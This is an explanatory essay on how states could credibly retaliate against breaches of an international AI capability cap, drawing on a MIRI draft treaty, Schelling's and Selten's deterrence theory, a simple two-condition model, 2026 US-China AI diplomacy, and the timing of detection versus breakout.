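# Credible retaliation against breaches of AI capability caps

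## Capability caps, breaches and the proposals for punishing them

A capability cap is an agreed limit on how powerful an AI system a state may build or run. People who want one mostly fear either that AI far more capable than humans will escape human control or that a single country will get it first and be able to dictate terms to everyone else. No great powers have agreed on a cap so far. If they did and one of them broke it, the others could abandon the cap themselves, cut off trade in chips, sabotage the offending project or bomb it. Each of these responses would also hurt the state that carried it out, and some could start a war. The problem of credible retaliation is that a rival that knows this may not believe the threat.

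A state that pauses AI development alone achieves little, so the proposals involve more than one state. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share that view, because it puts numbers on a cap.

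### What a cap would limit

Developers make a modern AI model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are in effect the model, so anyone who copies the file containing them has it. Compute is the amount of calculation involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The largest runs need many thousands of specialized chips, which companies keep in data centers, large buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Running the finished model, known as inference, uses the same sort of chips.

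Compute is the easiest of these things to cap. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance notice and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, many with openly released weights. A treaty cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can limit how much further training people do on them.

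The draft also has a hardware limit. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. (Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice.) One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the draft uses for counting, and the rest is division:

| Limit in the draft | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
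|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and approval begin | 10²² | about 7 days | under 2 minutes |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10²³ | about 10 weeks | about 17 minutes |
| Ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | about 2 years | under 3 hours |

These times assume peak speed. Real runs reach perhaps half of that, so they would take about twice as long. The 16-chip column shows the reason for the hardware limit, since someone training in a basement with that many chips would need years to reach the prohibited range. Data centers with 100,000 chips already exist, and a government that controls one could cross the line in an afternoon, before any rival had met to discuss a response. Retaliation could realistically affect only whether the state goes ahead and how far it gets afterwards, because it would come too late to prevent the crossing itself.

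Scher and colleagues deliberately set the compute cap below what companies had already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As precedents, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and forced navies to scrap dozens of them, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Unlike a limit on explosive yield, a fixed compute cap becomes less restrictive over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly threefold a year, on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years into the agreement would produce what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. A state could therefore obey the cap and still end up with the systems it was meant to prevent.

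Governments could cap ability directly by outlawing any model that passes an agreed test, say of breaking into computer networks. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but they settle for capping compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a test afterwards comes when the weights already exist. Their draft would still let international staff halt an approved run if monitoring turned up worrying capabilities. An ability cap would also give states plenty to argue about. A state could dispute the test, submit a weakened version of its model, or exceed the cap without knowing it.

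The remaining option is to cap activities, whatever their size. An obvious candidate is AI research that AI systems carry out without human help to build their own successors, which some strategists call intelligence recursion. The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods in general, with a list of approved techniques for any run large enough to need monitoring. This is the draft's most intrusive part, and Scher and colleagues are visibly unhappy about it, but they see little choice given the threefold yearly gain. They also concede that their rules concentrate on training because they hoped to stop before anyone had built AI that could automate much of AI development. If such a model already exists, a cap has to cover inference too, which means policing what people do with models they already have.

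### What a breach looks like

A breach is any act that breaks the cap, open or secret. In an open breach, a government announces that it is leaving, or sends the inspectors home and starts the banned training run. North Korea did roughly this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it tested a bomb. A secret breach of a compute cap might involve an undeclared cluster, or a declared data center whose operators lie about what the chips are doing. Under an ability cap, a secret breach would mean lying about test results. A forbidden research program needs the fewest resources, perhaps a small team and some chips that would have been in use anyway.

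A state could also get around the caps in small steps. It might train a model at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and blame an accounting error, keep several clusters of 15 chips in the same city, or split the retraining of an old model into pieces that each stay under the limit. The draft addresses some of this by banning states from splitting up clusters and from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But no single step seems worth causing a crisis over, and a patient government could take many of them.

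Some breaches will be accidental. Under the draft, a state that discovers an illegal run on its own territory must report and stop it. But the draft also requires everyone to treat unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption is severe but has some logic, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies and a cheat will always have an innocent explanation. However, it leaves other states with no good way to tell a careless laboratory from a national program, and the two presumably call for different responses.

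The worst case is a breakout, a sustained attempt to build AI beyond the cap. Breakout time is how long it takes to gain an advantage that others can no longer undo. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their plan makes breakout time too short because it leaves the world's AI chips in working order. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might extend it to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are betting that good monitoring and political will can make up for the shorter breakout time.

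The draft puts an Executive Council in charge. Its first members are the United States and China, and both must agree to any new decision. That might work well against a breach by a third country. If one of the two commits the breach, it can block the council, and any response has to come mainly from the other acting on its own behalf.

### Denial and punishment

A state can deter a breach by denial, which means making the breach likely to fail, or by punishment, which means threatening harm that outweighs the gains even if the breach succeeds. Corrupting a rival's training run is denial. Sanctions are mostly punishment, although cutting off chips also makes the project harder to finish. Bombing a data center is partly denial and partly punishment. Scher and colleagues count denial among the reasons for gathering chips into declared facilities, where other states could disable them more easily.

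The distinction matters more for capability caps than for most arms control, because punishment normally comes after the offense, and a state that had built a controllable superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. The threat of later punishment would therefore do very little to deter a breakout. It makes more sense against slow or partial breaches, where the offender stays vulnerable and has something to lose.

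### How the idea of enforcement by force arose

Proposals to use force to stop a rival from finishing a weapon are older than AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They add that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place.

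For AI, the idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. An open letter had just asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too weak. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exception for militaries, a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and tracking of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, but he wanted nuclear-armed governments to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

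Yudkowsky's example was a country outside the agreement. Bombing a data center in a small state that never signed is very different from bombing one in China or the United States, and the article offered much less on the second case.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, took up that case in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The argument now came from people with far more standing in Washington. They dropped the moratorium. In their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival powers deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and they argue that the great powers are already in this position, even without an agreement. This avoids negotiating a cap, which would be very hard. But with no agreed cap, each state decides for itself which foreign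 project is dangerous enough to attack, and its rival may set a different threshold. The MIRI draft of November 2025 returned to a written limit, with diplomacy and sanctions as the first responses to a breach and disruption of the offending project as a later one.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No government has adopted any of these schemes. The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026, with modest results.

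After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The presidents signed nothing on AI, as Stan pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

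Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September went a little further. The two governments set up the dialogue, to cover "risks and benefits", and agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The Chinese version uses "AI", while the White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so an American statement about "super intelligence" is not necessarily about superintelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what notice each side would have to give the other. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set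 up AI safety channel* that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, at a summit with "no major breakthroughs".

Before the third meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead, according to the same report. The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),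 Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks.

Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work in practice. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it covers the use of AI in war and would leave each free to train the most powerful system it can.

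Bessent said in the same interview that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. These controls limit China's compute, but the United States imposes them, and China has not agreed to any cap that it could breach. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists import duties and a tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

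## What makes a threat of retaliation credible

A threat of retaliation can fail even when the state making it has the missiles, hackers or control over chip exports it needs to punish a breach. The government considering the breach will also wonder whether its rival would retaliate once the forbidden system is running, when retaliation is still as dangerous as before. For this reason, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that applies a checklist from deterrence theory to threats of AI sabotage, treats capability and will as separate requirements.

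The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody doubted American troops would defend California. But he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France, even though the troops could fight in either place. He added that governments sometimes bluff, but they also make sincere threats and then change their minds when the time comes. A rival may therefore believe that a government means its threat and still expect it to change its mind.

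### Empty threats

This problem has a precise version in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what other people choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. The German economist Reinhard Selten saw that some of these equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. According to Econlib, he introduced a stricter test, called subgame perfection, in 1965.

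In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) explains the test with two companies. The incumbent has a monopoly worth 300, and a newcomer can enter the market at a cost of 10. If it does, the incumbent can share the market, which leaves 50 for itself and 40 for the newcomer, or start a price war, which leaves the incumbent with nothing and the newcomer with a loss of 10. The incumbent announces that it will fight. If the newcomer believes this and stays out, the incumbent keeps its 300 without having to fight, and neither company could do better by changing its plan alone. But if the newcomer enters anyway, the incumbent will share the market, because 50 is better than nothing. The newcomer can work this out in advance, so it enters.

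A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onward. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form an equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. The usual way to find them is to start with the last decision and work backward. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared, Mäler called threats that fail this test "empty", because the player would have no interest in carrying them out when the time came.

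A state thinking of breaking a capability cap is in the same position as the newcomer. Its rival's earlier statements matter only if they change what the rival will prefer to do once the cap is broken.

A threat to retaliate can lack credibility even if retaliation would hurt the violator more than the punisher. Rasmusen makes this point with nuisance lawsuits, in which a plaintiff with a hopeless case threatens to go to trial to get a settlement. Even if the trial would cost the defendant ten times as much as it would cost the plaintiff, the threat is empty, because the defendant knows the plaintiff would lose money by going to court. Likewise, a government that would suffer less than its rival in a trade war may still prefer to avoid one.

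*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) distinguishes threats from warnings. People who make a threat say they will do something that they would rather not do when the time comes, while people who give a warning point out something that they would want to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, and he only has to make himself understood. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser has some reason to doubt him.

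### Two conditions for deterrence

The decisions of the violator and the punisher fit into a small model. Suppose a state gains G from a breach that nobody answers, and nothing from keeping to the cap. Its rival detects the breach in time with probability q and, having detected it, answers with probability r. The answer removes a fraction e of the gain and adds a cost K, which covers things like lost trade, wrecked buildings and the money wasted on the project. The breach is then worth G − q × r × (eG + K) on average. Deterrence holds when this is negative:

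q × r × (eG + K) > G

The punisher decides later, once it knows about the breach. Let H be the harm that the breach would do to it. The answer prevents a fraction e of that harm, has a direct cost C, and brings a probability x of a war that would cost the punisher W. The punisher acts when the harm prevented is greater than the expected cost:

e × H > C + xW

The numbers below are invented only to show how the conditions work, and their scale is arbitrary. In both columns, G is 100, H is 80, C is 5, x is 0.05 and W is 1,000.

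| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of timely detection (q) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of an answer (r) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of the gain and the harm removed (e) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Added cost to the violator (K) | 40 | 20 |
| Violator's expected loss, against a gain of 100 | 105 | 28 |
| Harm the punisher prevents | 72 | 48 |
| Punisher's expected cost | 55 | 55 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |
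| Does the punisher act? | Yes | No |

For the strong response, the violator's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × (90 + 40), or about 105. For the weak one, it is 0.7 × 0.5 × (60 + 20), or 28. The punisher's loss is 5 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 55, in both cases.

Even the strong response only just works. If the chance of an answer slipped from 90 to 85 percent, the violator's expected loss would fall to about 99, and it would expect to gain overall from the breach. The punisher's margin is also thin. The risk of war makes up 50 of its expected loss of 55, and if that risk rose from 5 to 7 percent, the loss would be 75, more than the 72 it could prevent. The punisher would then hold back for fear that its own attack might start a war, which is known as self-deterrence.

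The fraction e appears in both conditions, and I think this is the most useful thing about the model.

A response that can stop the breach takes more away from the violator and gives the punisher more reason to act. With these numbers, the punisher acts only if the response prevents at least 69 percent of the harm. A violator who knew this would expect no retaliation if the response would prevent only 60 percent, so the 0.5 in the right-hand column is too high, and the expected loss of 28 should be close to zero.

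Pure punishment does badly by this standard. If e is zero, the punisher loses 55 and prevents no harm, however painful K may be for the other side. In Schelling's terms, a state gives a warning when it can stop the breach. If it can only hurt the violator, it is making a threat and needs some further motive to carry it out.

Raising the stakes pulls the two conditions in opposite directions. With q, r and e all at 0.9, K has to be more than a third of G. If the violator expects to gain 1,000 instead of 100, the added cost has to be at least 335. MIRI's essay makes a similar argument in words: sabotage that merely delays a project is unlikely to deter a government that expects the project to bring lasting dominance. But if H is also ten times as large, the punisher has every reason to act, since even the weak response now prevents 480 of harm at a cost of 55. Very high stakes therefore make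 retaliation easier to believe in and the breach harder to deter. That is an uncomfortable combination, because both governments may go ahead. (It also brings in the old logic of preventive war.)

### Binding oneself in advance

One remedy is for the punisher to change its own future preferences. Suppose it would lose an amount B by backing down. It then acts when eH + B is greater than C + xW. For the weak response, a B of 8 would be enough, since eH + B would be 56 and C + xW is 55. For pure punishment, B would have to be above 55.

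Schelling describes several ways for the side making a threat to ensure that it would suffer by backing down, or that it couldn't back down at all. A driver can go too fast to stop in time. An army can burn the bridge behind it, so that its enemy can no longer count on its retreat. A government can give the decision to someone who will want to carry out the threat, or make the threat so publicly that its leaders would look like cowards if they didn't follow through. Stationing American troops in Europe during the Cold War worked partly in this way, because a Soviet attack would have involved the United States even if its leaders no longer wanted that.

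Under a capability cap, a government could announce a red line, obtain its legislature's authority to respond before any breach, or agree to sanctions that begin automatically. It could also pay some of the costs of retaliation in advance. In a second version of Rasmusen's lawsuit, the plaintiff pays the lawyer in advance and can't get the money back. Going to trial then costs the plaintiff nothing more, so even a small chance of winning makes the trial worthwhile and the threat credible. A state that prepared its sabotage or its substitute suppliers years ahead would do much the same. In the example, though, this would help very little. Removing the whole direct cost of 5 still leaves the weak response at 48 against 50, because spending in advance doesn't remove the risk of war.

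Words alone can bind a government to some extent. In October 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. This contradicted his own policy of keeping responses in proportion, but Schelling found the statement not entirely incredible and thought it had raised the chance that a single explosion would lead to full-scale nuclear war. Nikita Khrushchev had gone further in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the Americans sent tanks to hold Berlin. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev might not have had any such rockets yet. He also doubted that a government which has to look responsible could keep up this sort of performance, because its rivals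 would expect it to think things over and give them another chance.

Binding oneself also removes options that might turn out to be valuable. A government that has irrevocably committed itself to bombing a data center over any breach will have to bomb one even if the breach is an accounting error. The violator can also use the same tactic. Schelling points out that the advantage in such contests goes to whoever commits first and leaves the other side the last clear chance to avoid a collision. If a state had copied the weights of a forbidden model to dozens of hidden sites, an attack would prevent very little, so e would be close to zero and the rival would lose its main reason for attacking.

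### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's other remedy is for threats that are too terrible to carry out on purpose. Normally a threat has to be definite, because someone who says only that he may act admits that he still has a choice. But a government can credibly threaten to do something that might get out of hand. The rival then has to worry about a major war, even if it is sure that nobody would choose one.

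A driver with an armed hitchhiker in the car can make a credible threat by creating a risk they both share. A threat to crash unless the hitchhiker throws his gun out of the window is hard to believe. But if the driver floors the accelerator, there is a real risk of a fatal accident, which the hitchhiker can end by complying. Because the driver shares this risk until then, it must be small enough for the driver to bear.

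Schelling calculates how large the risk should be to deter a breach. Suppose an unanswered breach is worth 1 to the violator, compliance is worth 0, and the violator loses X if the disaster happens. If a breach brings the disaster with probability π, its expected value to the violator is (1 − π) − πX, which is negative when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). So if the disaster would be 19 times as bad for the violator as the breach is good, a risk just above 5 percent is enough.

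There is also a limit to how much risk the punisher should threaten, because even a large threat can fail. The violator may have misunderstood the message or lost control of its own people. Let P be the chance of such a failure, π the risk of disaster if the threat fails, and Y the punisher's loss in the disaster, with successful deterrence worth 1. The threat is worth making only if 1 − P − PπY is greater than zero. With illustrative values of 10 percent for P and 100 for Y, a threat of certain disaster has an expected value of −9.1, so no sensible government would make it. Threatening a 6 percent risk has an expected value of +0.3. Any risk between 5 and 9 percent both deters the violator and leaves the punisher better off than making no threat.

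A government has to create the risk through its actions. Schelling remarks that it cannot simply announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to take a step, such as blockading ports or jamming communications, that leaves everyone a little less sure they can keep the conflict under control.

In the two-condition model, the risk of war therefore raises both the punisher's expected loss and K. If the violator would lose 800 in a war, a 5 percent chance of war accounts for the entire 40 in the left-hand column. At a 1 percent chance, the punisher's expected loss drops to 15, and it would retaliate even if doing so prevented only a fifth of the harm, but the risk would then add only 8 to K. Schelling also saw this difficulty and warned that too much safety could weaken the threat.

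### Reputation

A government might also punish one breach to discourage the next, but Selten's argument counts against this. Suppose the monopolist from Rasmusen's example has shops in 20 towns, with a possible competitor in each, and the competitors decide one after another whether to enter. The monopolist would fight a price war in the first town only to deter the later competitors. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the monopolist will share the market there. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town can't deter the twentieth competitor, and the monopolist shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the monopolist never fights.

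Selten himself didn't believe that people would behave like this. In *The Chain Store Paradox* he wrote that even well-informed players could not be expected to follow the theory, and he called the disagreement disturbing. The backward reasoning depends on everyone knowing exactly when the contest ends and what the monopolist wants. If competitors suspect that the owner might enjoy a price war, an early fight does tell them something, and it may be worth the money. (Punishment can pay for other reasons when states deal with each other repeatedly and can withdraw their cooperation.)

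Leaders have acted as though reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. It is less certain whether rivals keep track of how a state has acted on its past threats. Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying in War on the Rocks, questioned the narrower claim that if a state fails to follow through once, its later threats will be ineffective. People rely on that claim when they argue that the American failure to bomb Syria encouraged Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine.

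Other skeptics go further and argue that governments judge a threat by the threatener's power and interests, and ignore its past behavior. In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reject this distinction because observers work out a state's interests partly from its past behavior. I find this persuasive, particularly for capability caps.

A government that lets several small breaches pass gives its rivals evidence that its H is low. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, describes them as an important step toward consensus that reputation matters and as clarifying the conditions under which it is likely to matter most.

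Leaders' belief that their government's reputation matters may be enough to make them retaliate. They will accept losses to protect that reputation even if other governments ignore it, and a violator who knows this should expect retaliation. The response to the first breach of a new cap would still be hard to predict, since no government has a record of punishing one, and its rivals would have to guess from how it behaved in quite different disputes.

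### What governments do after detection

When the main worry about arms control was how to catch cheats, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He made this argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the RAND Corporation, and followed it in January 1961 with a Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes Iklé's warning that a state may cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

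Iklé expected governments to find reasons for doing nothing. The injured state might consider its long-term policies more important than answering a past violation. World opinion would do little, because people forget quickly. International organizations could help maintain the will to punish, but the violator could exploit their weaknesses. Economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, and would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one.

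Iklé also divided military responses into restorative measures, which return the injured state to the position it would have had without the agreement, and punitive measures, which go beyond that. He thought restorative measures would deter poorly, because a cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". The model gives the same result. A purely restorative response has a K of zero, so the violator's expected loss is q × r × e × G, which cannot exceed G. At worst the violator ends up where it would have been without the agreement, and it gains if nobody notices or nobody responds. To deter, the injured state has to impose an additional loss, and Iklé wrote that it must be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice" of heavier defense spending and the risk of fiercer military competition.

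Roberts, writing 40 years later, adds that agreements with many members have a further weakness, because a violation may pose no danger to most of them. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear cheating, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Roberts also suspects that some American allies found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. If a breach of an AI cap threatened human survival, every member would have a large H. But if it looked like a modest commercial advantage for one country, other members would probably show little interest or argue about the evidence.

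The historical cases mostly support Iklé. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, examines German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Iraq's defiance of United Nations disarmament demands, and North Korea's nuclear program. The study includes only cases in which somebody had cheated, so it can't show how often deterrence works, but it is more informative about what happened after the cheating. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully in compliance.

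The radar is also the clearest example of detection failing to deter. Negotiators had thought such a violation very unlikely, because the other side was almost certain to see it. The Soviet Union built the radar anyway, and Koch and colleagues conclude that it expected a response it could tolerate. In the model's terms, q was close to 1 and the expected r or K was low. The United States then insisted for more than six years that the radar come down, and it succeeded, helped by the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's government.

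In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Britain and France had tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927, and several members of the Security Council wanted to resume normal trade with Iraq. Koch and colleagues find that the threat of military action was often the most effective inducement, but their evidence is mixed. They judge the 1998 bombing of Iraq counterproductive, and the 2003 invasion settled the question of compliance at "enormous" cost.

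### What the model leaves out

The model uses one set of values for q, r, e and K, but the violator acts on its own estimates, which the punisher can't see. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A punisher with an excellent method of sabotage could therefore deter nobody if the method is secret. Leaders also don't simply compare average outcomes. MIRI's essay notes that some might avoid a gamble that looks favorable on average because they would probably lose, while others might take extreme risks because they fear what a rival's AI would do to them.

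The model also assumes that a state which keeps to the cap is safe. If its rival might punish it by mistake, compliance becomes less attractive. Once an innocent state's chance of suffering the same added cost of 40 is above roughly 13 percent, breaking the cap becomes the better choice, even against the strong response. Fear of being cheated has a similar effect. If staying within the cap while others leave it would cost a state 20 on average, a breach has to carry an expected loss of at least 120 to deter it. A benefit of 20 for compliance would instead lower the required loss to 80. Mueller lists such inducements among the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects, alongside better defenses and threats of retaliation.

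The model includes only one breach and one response. Real governments can start with a mild response and see what happens, and their targets can retaliate. A violator can also proceed in small steps. If the breach with a harm of 80 is split into ten steps that each do 8, a response that is 90 percent effective prevents about 7 of harm per step. The expected loss from responding stays at 55 each time, assuming every response carries the same risk of war. A punisher that judged each step separately would therefore not respond to any of them.

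## Recognising a breach in time to respond

In the deterrence model, q is the chance that a rival detects a breach in time to respond. It depends on timing as well as on how good the rival's spies are.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, describe a world in which countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage. It works only if each country can detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any other can break out. Counting from the start of the breach, this means:

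detection time + decision time + time for the response to take effect < breakout time

The numbers in these two examples are invented.

| | Slow breakout | Fast breakout |
|---|---|---|
| What the violator does | Builds a secret data center, then trains and improves a model | Sets existing models to AI research on chips it already has |
| Breakout time | 24 months | 3 months |
| Rival detects the breach | after 8 months | after 1.5 months |
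| Rival decides what to do | 3 months | 1 month |
| Response takes effect | 6 months | 1 month |
| Total for the rival | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| Result | 7 months to spare | 2 weeks too late |

In the slow case, the violator spends a year on construction and another year on training and research. The rival notices the construction after eight months, which gives it time to consult allies and try a mild response. If that fails, the rival has seven months left to try something else.

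In the fast case there is no building work to notice. If a spy reports the breach after six weeks and the government decides in a month, which would be quick, a cyberattack that takes another month to prepare would come too late. A missile strike might need only a day or two, and would beat the deadline by about two weeks. A short breakout therefore pushes governments toward the most violent responses, because those are also the fastest. To keep the cyberattack as an option, the rival would have to detect the breach within a month or decide in under two weeks.

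Real governments would also have to guess the breakout time. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) finds no clear points of no return and warns that people may recognize one only after passing it. A cautious government will assume it has little time, and so will act on weaker evidence.

### What a rival can see

Large data centers are the hardest part of an AI program to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so big and hot that they are difficult to put underground. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images and checks of the local power grid should reveal a site like that. By contrast, the 16 chips that the MIRI draft would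 allow outside monitored facilities use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles.

Chips are easy to count when they are new, because a small number of factories produce nearly all the high-end ones, but counting them gets harder once they have changed hands. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave none of the formal records that investigators normally follow, and that a government expecting a cap might stockpile chips beforehand. Some chips will also be in military data centers that no state wants to show to foreigners.

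The absence of researchers can also reveal a secret program. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so if a government moved many of them into a secret project, somebody would probably notice that they had gone.

For anything else, a rival needs informants or intercepted messages. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI laboratories in 2025 as remarkably lax. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that China may find this spying easier than its rivals do, since its own companies work closely with a state that watches for spies. However, leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can see what those models can do. Barnett and Scher note that under any system of mutual threats, laboratories would need security good enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet poor enough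 for rival governments to look in.

### What a rival can miss

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after developing it with far less money and infrastructure than the leading American models had needed. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Satellite images can't show algorithms, model designs or more efficient ways of learning from data, but Arnold concludes that a rival has to follow these as well as chips, compute and data centers.

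Algorithmic progress can also bring a forbidden model within a state's reach without the state buying new hardware. The MIRI draft assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, but Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in less than 14 months at the sixtyfold rate.

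Other gains come after pretraining, the big training run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a rival who knew a model's loss exactly could still badly underestimate the finished system.

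A rival can also miss a breach made in steps too small to punish one by one. A violator would usually have to plan this, but automated research is likely to advance in small steps even without a plan. In MIRI's essay on deterrence, David Abecassis expects the help AI gives AI researchers to grow smoothly, in which case no month will look very different from the one before.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

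Arnold worries that a rival may miss a real breakout, for example because its spies fail to hear of a powerful new model design, or may raise a false alarm. In his example of a false alarm, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it takes to be a bid for superintelligence, when China is only getting ready to launch a national cloud computing service.

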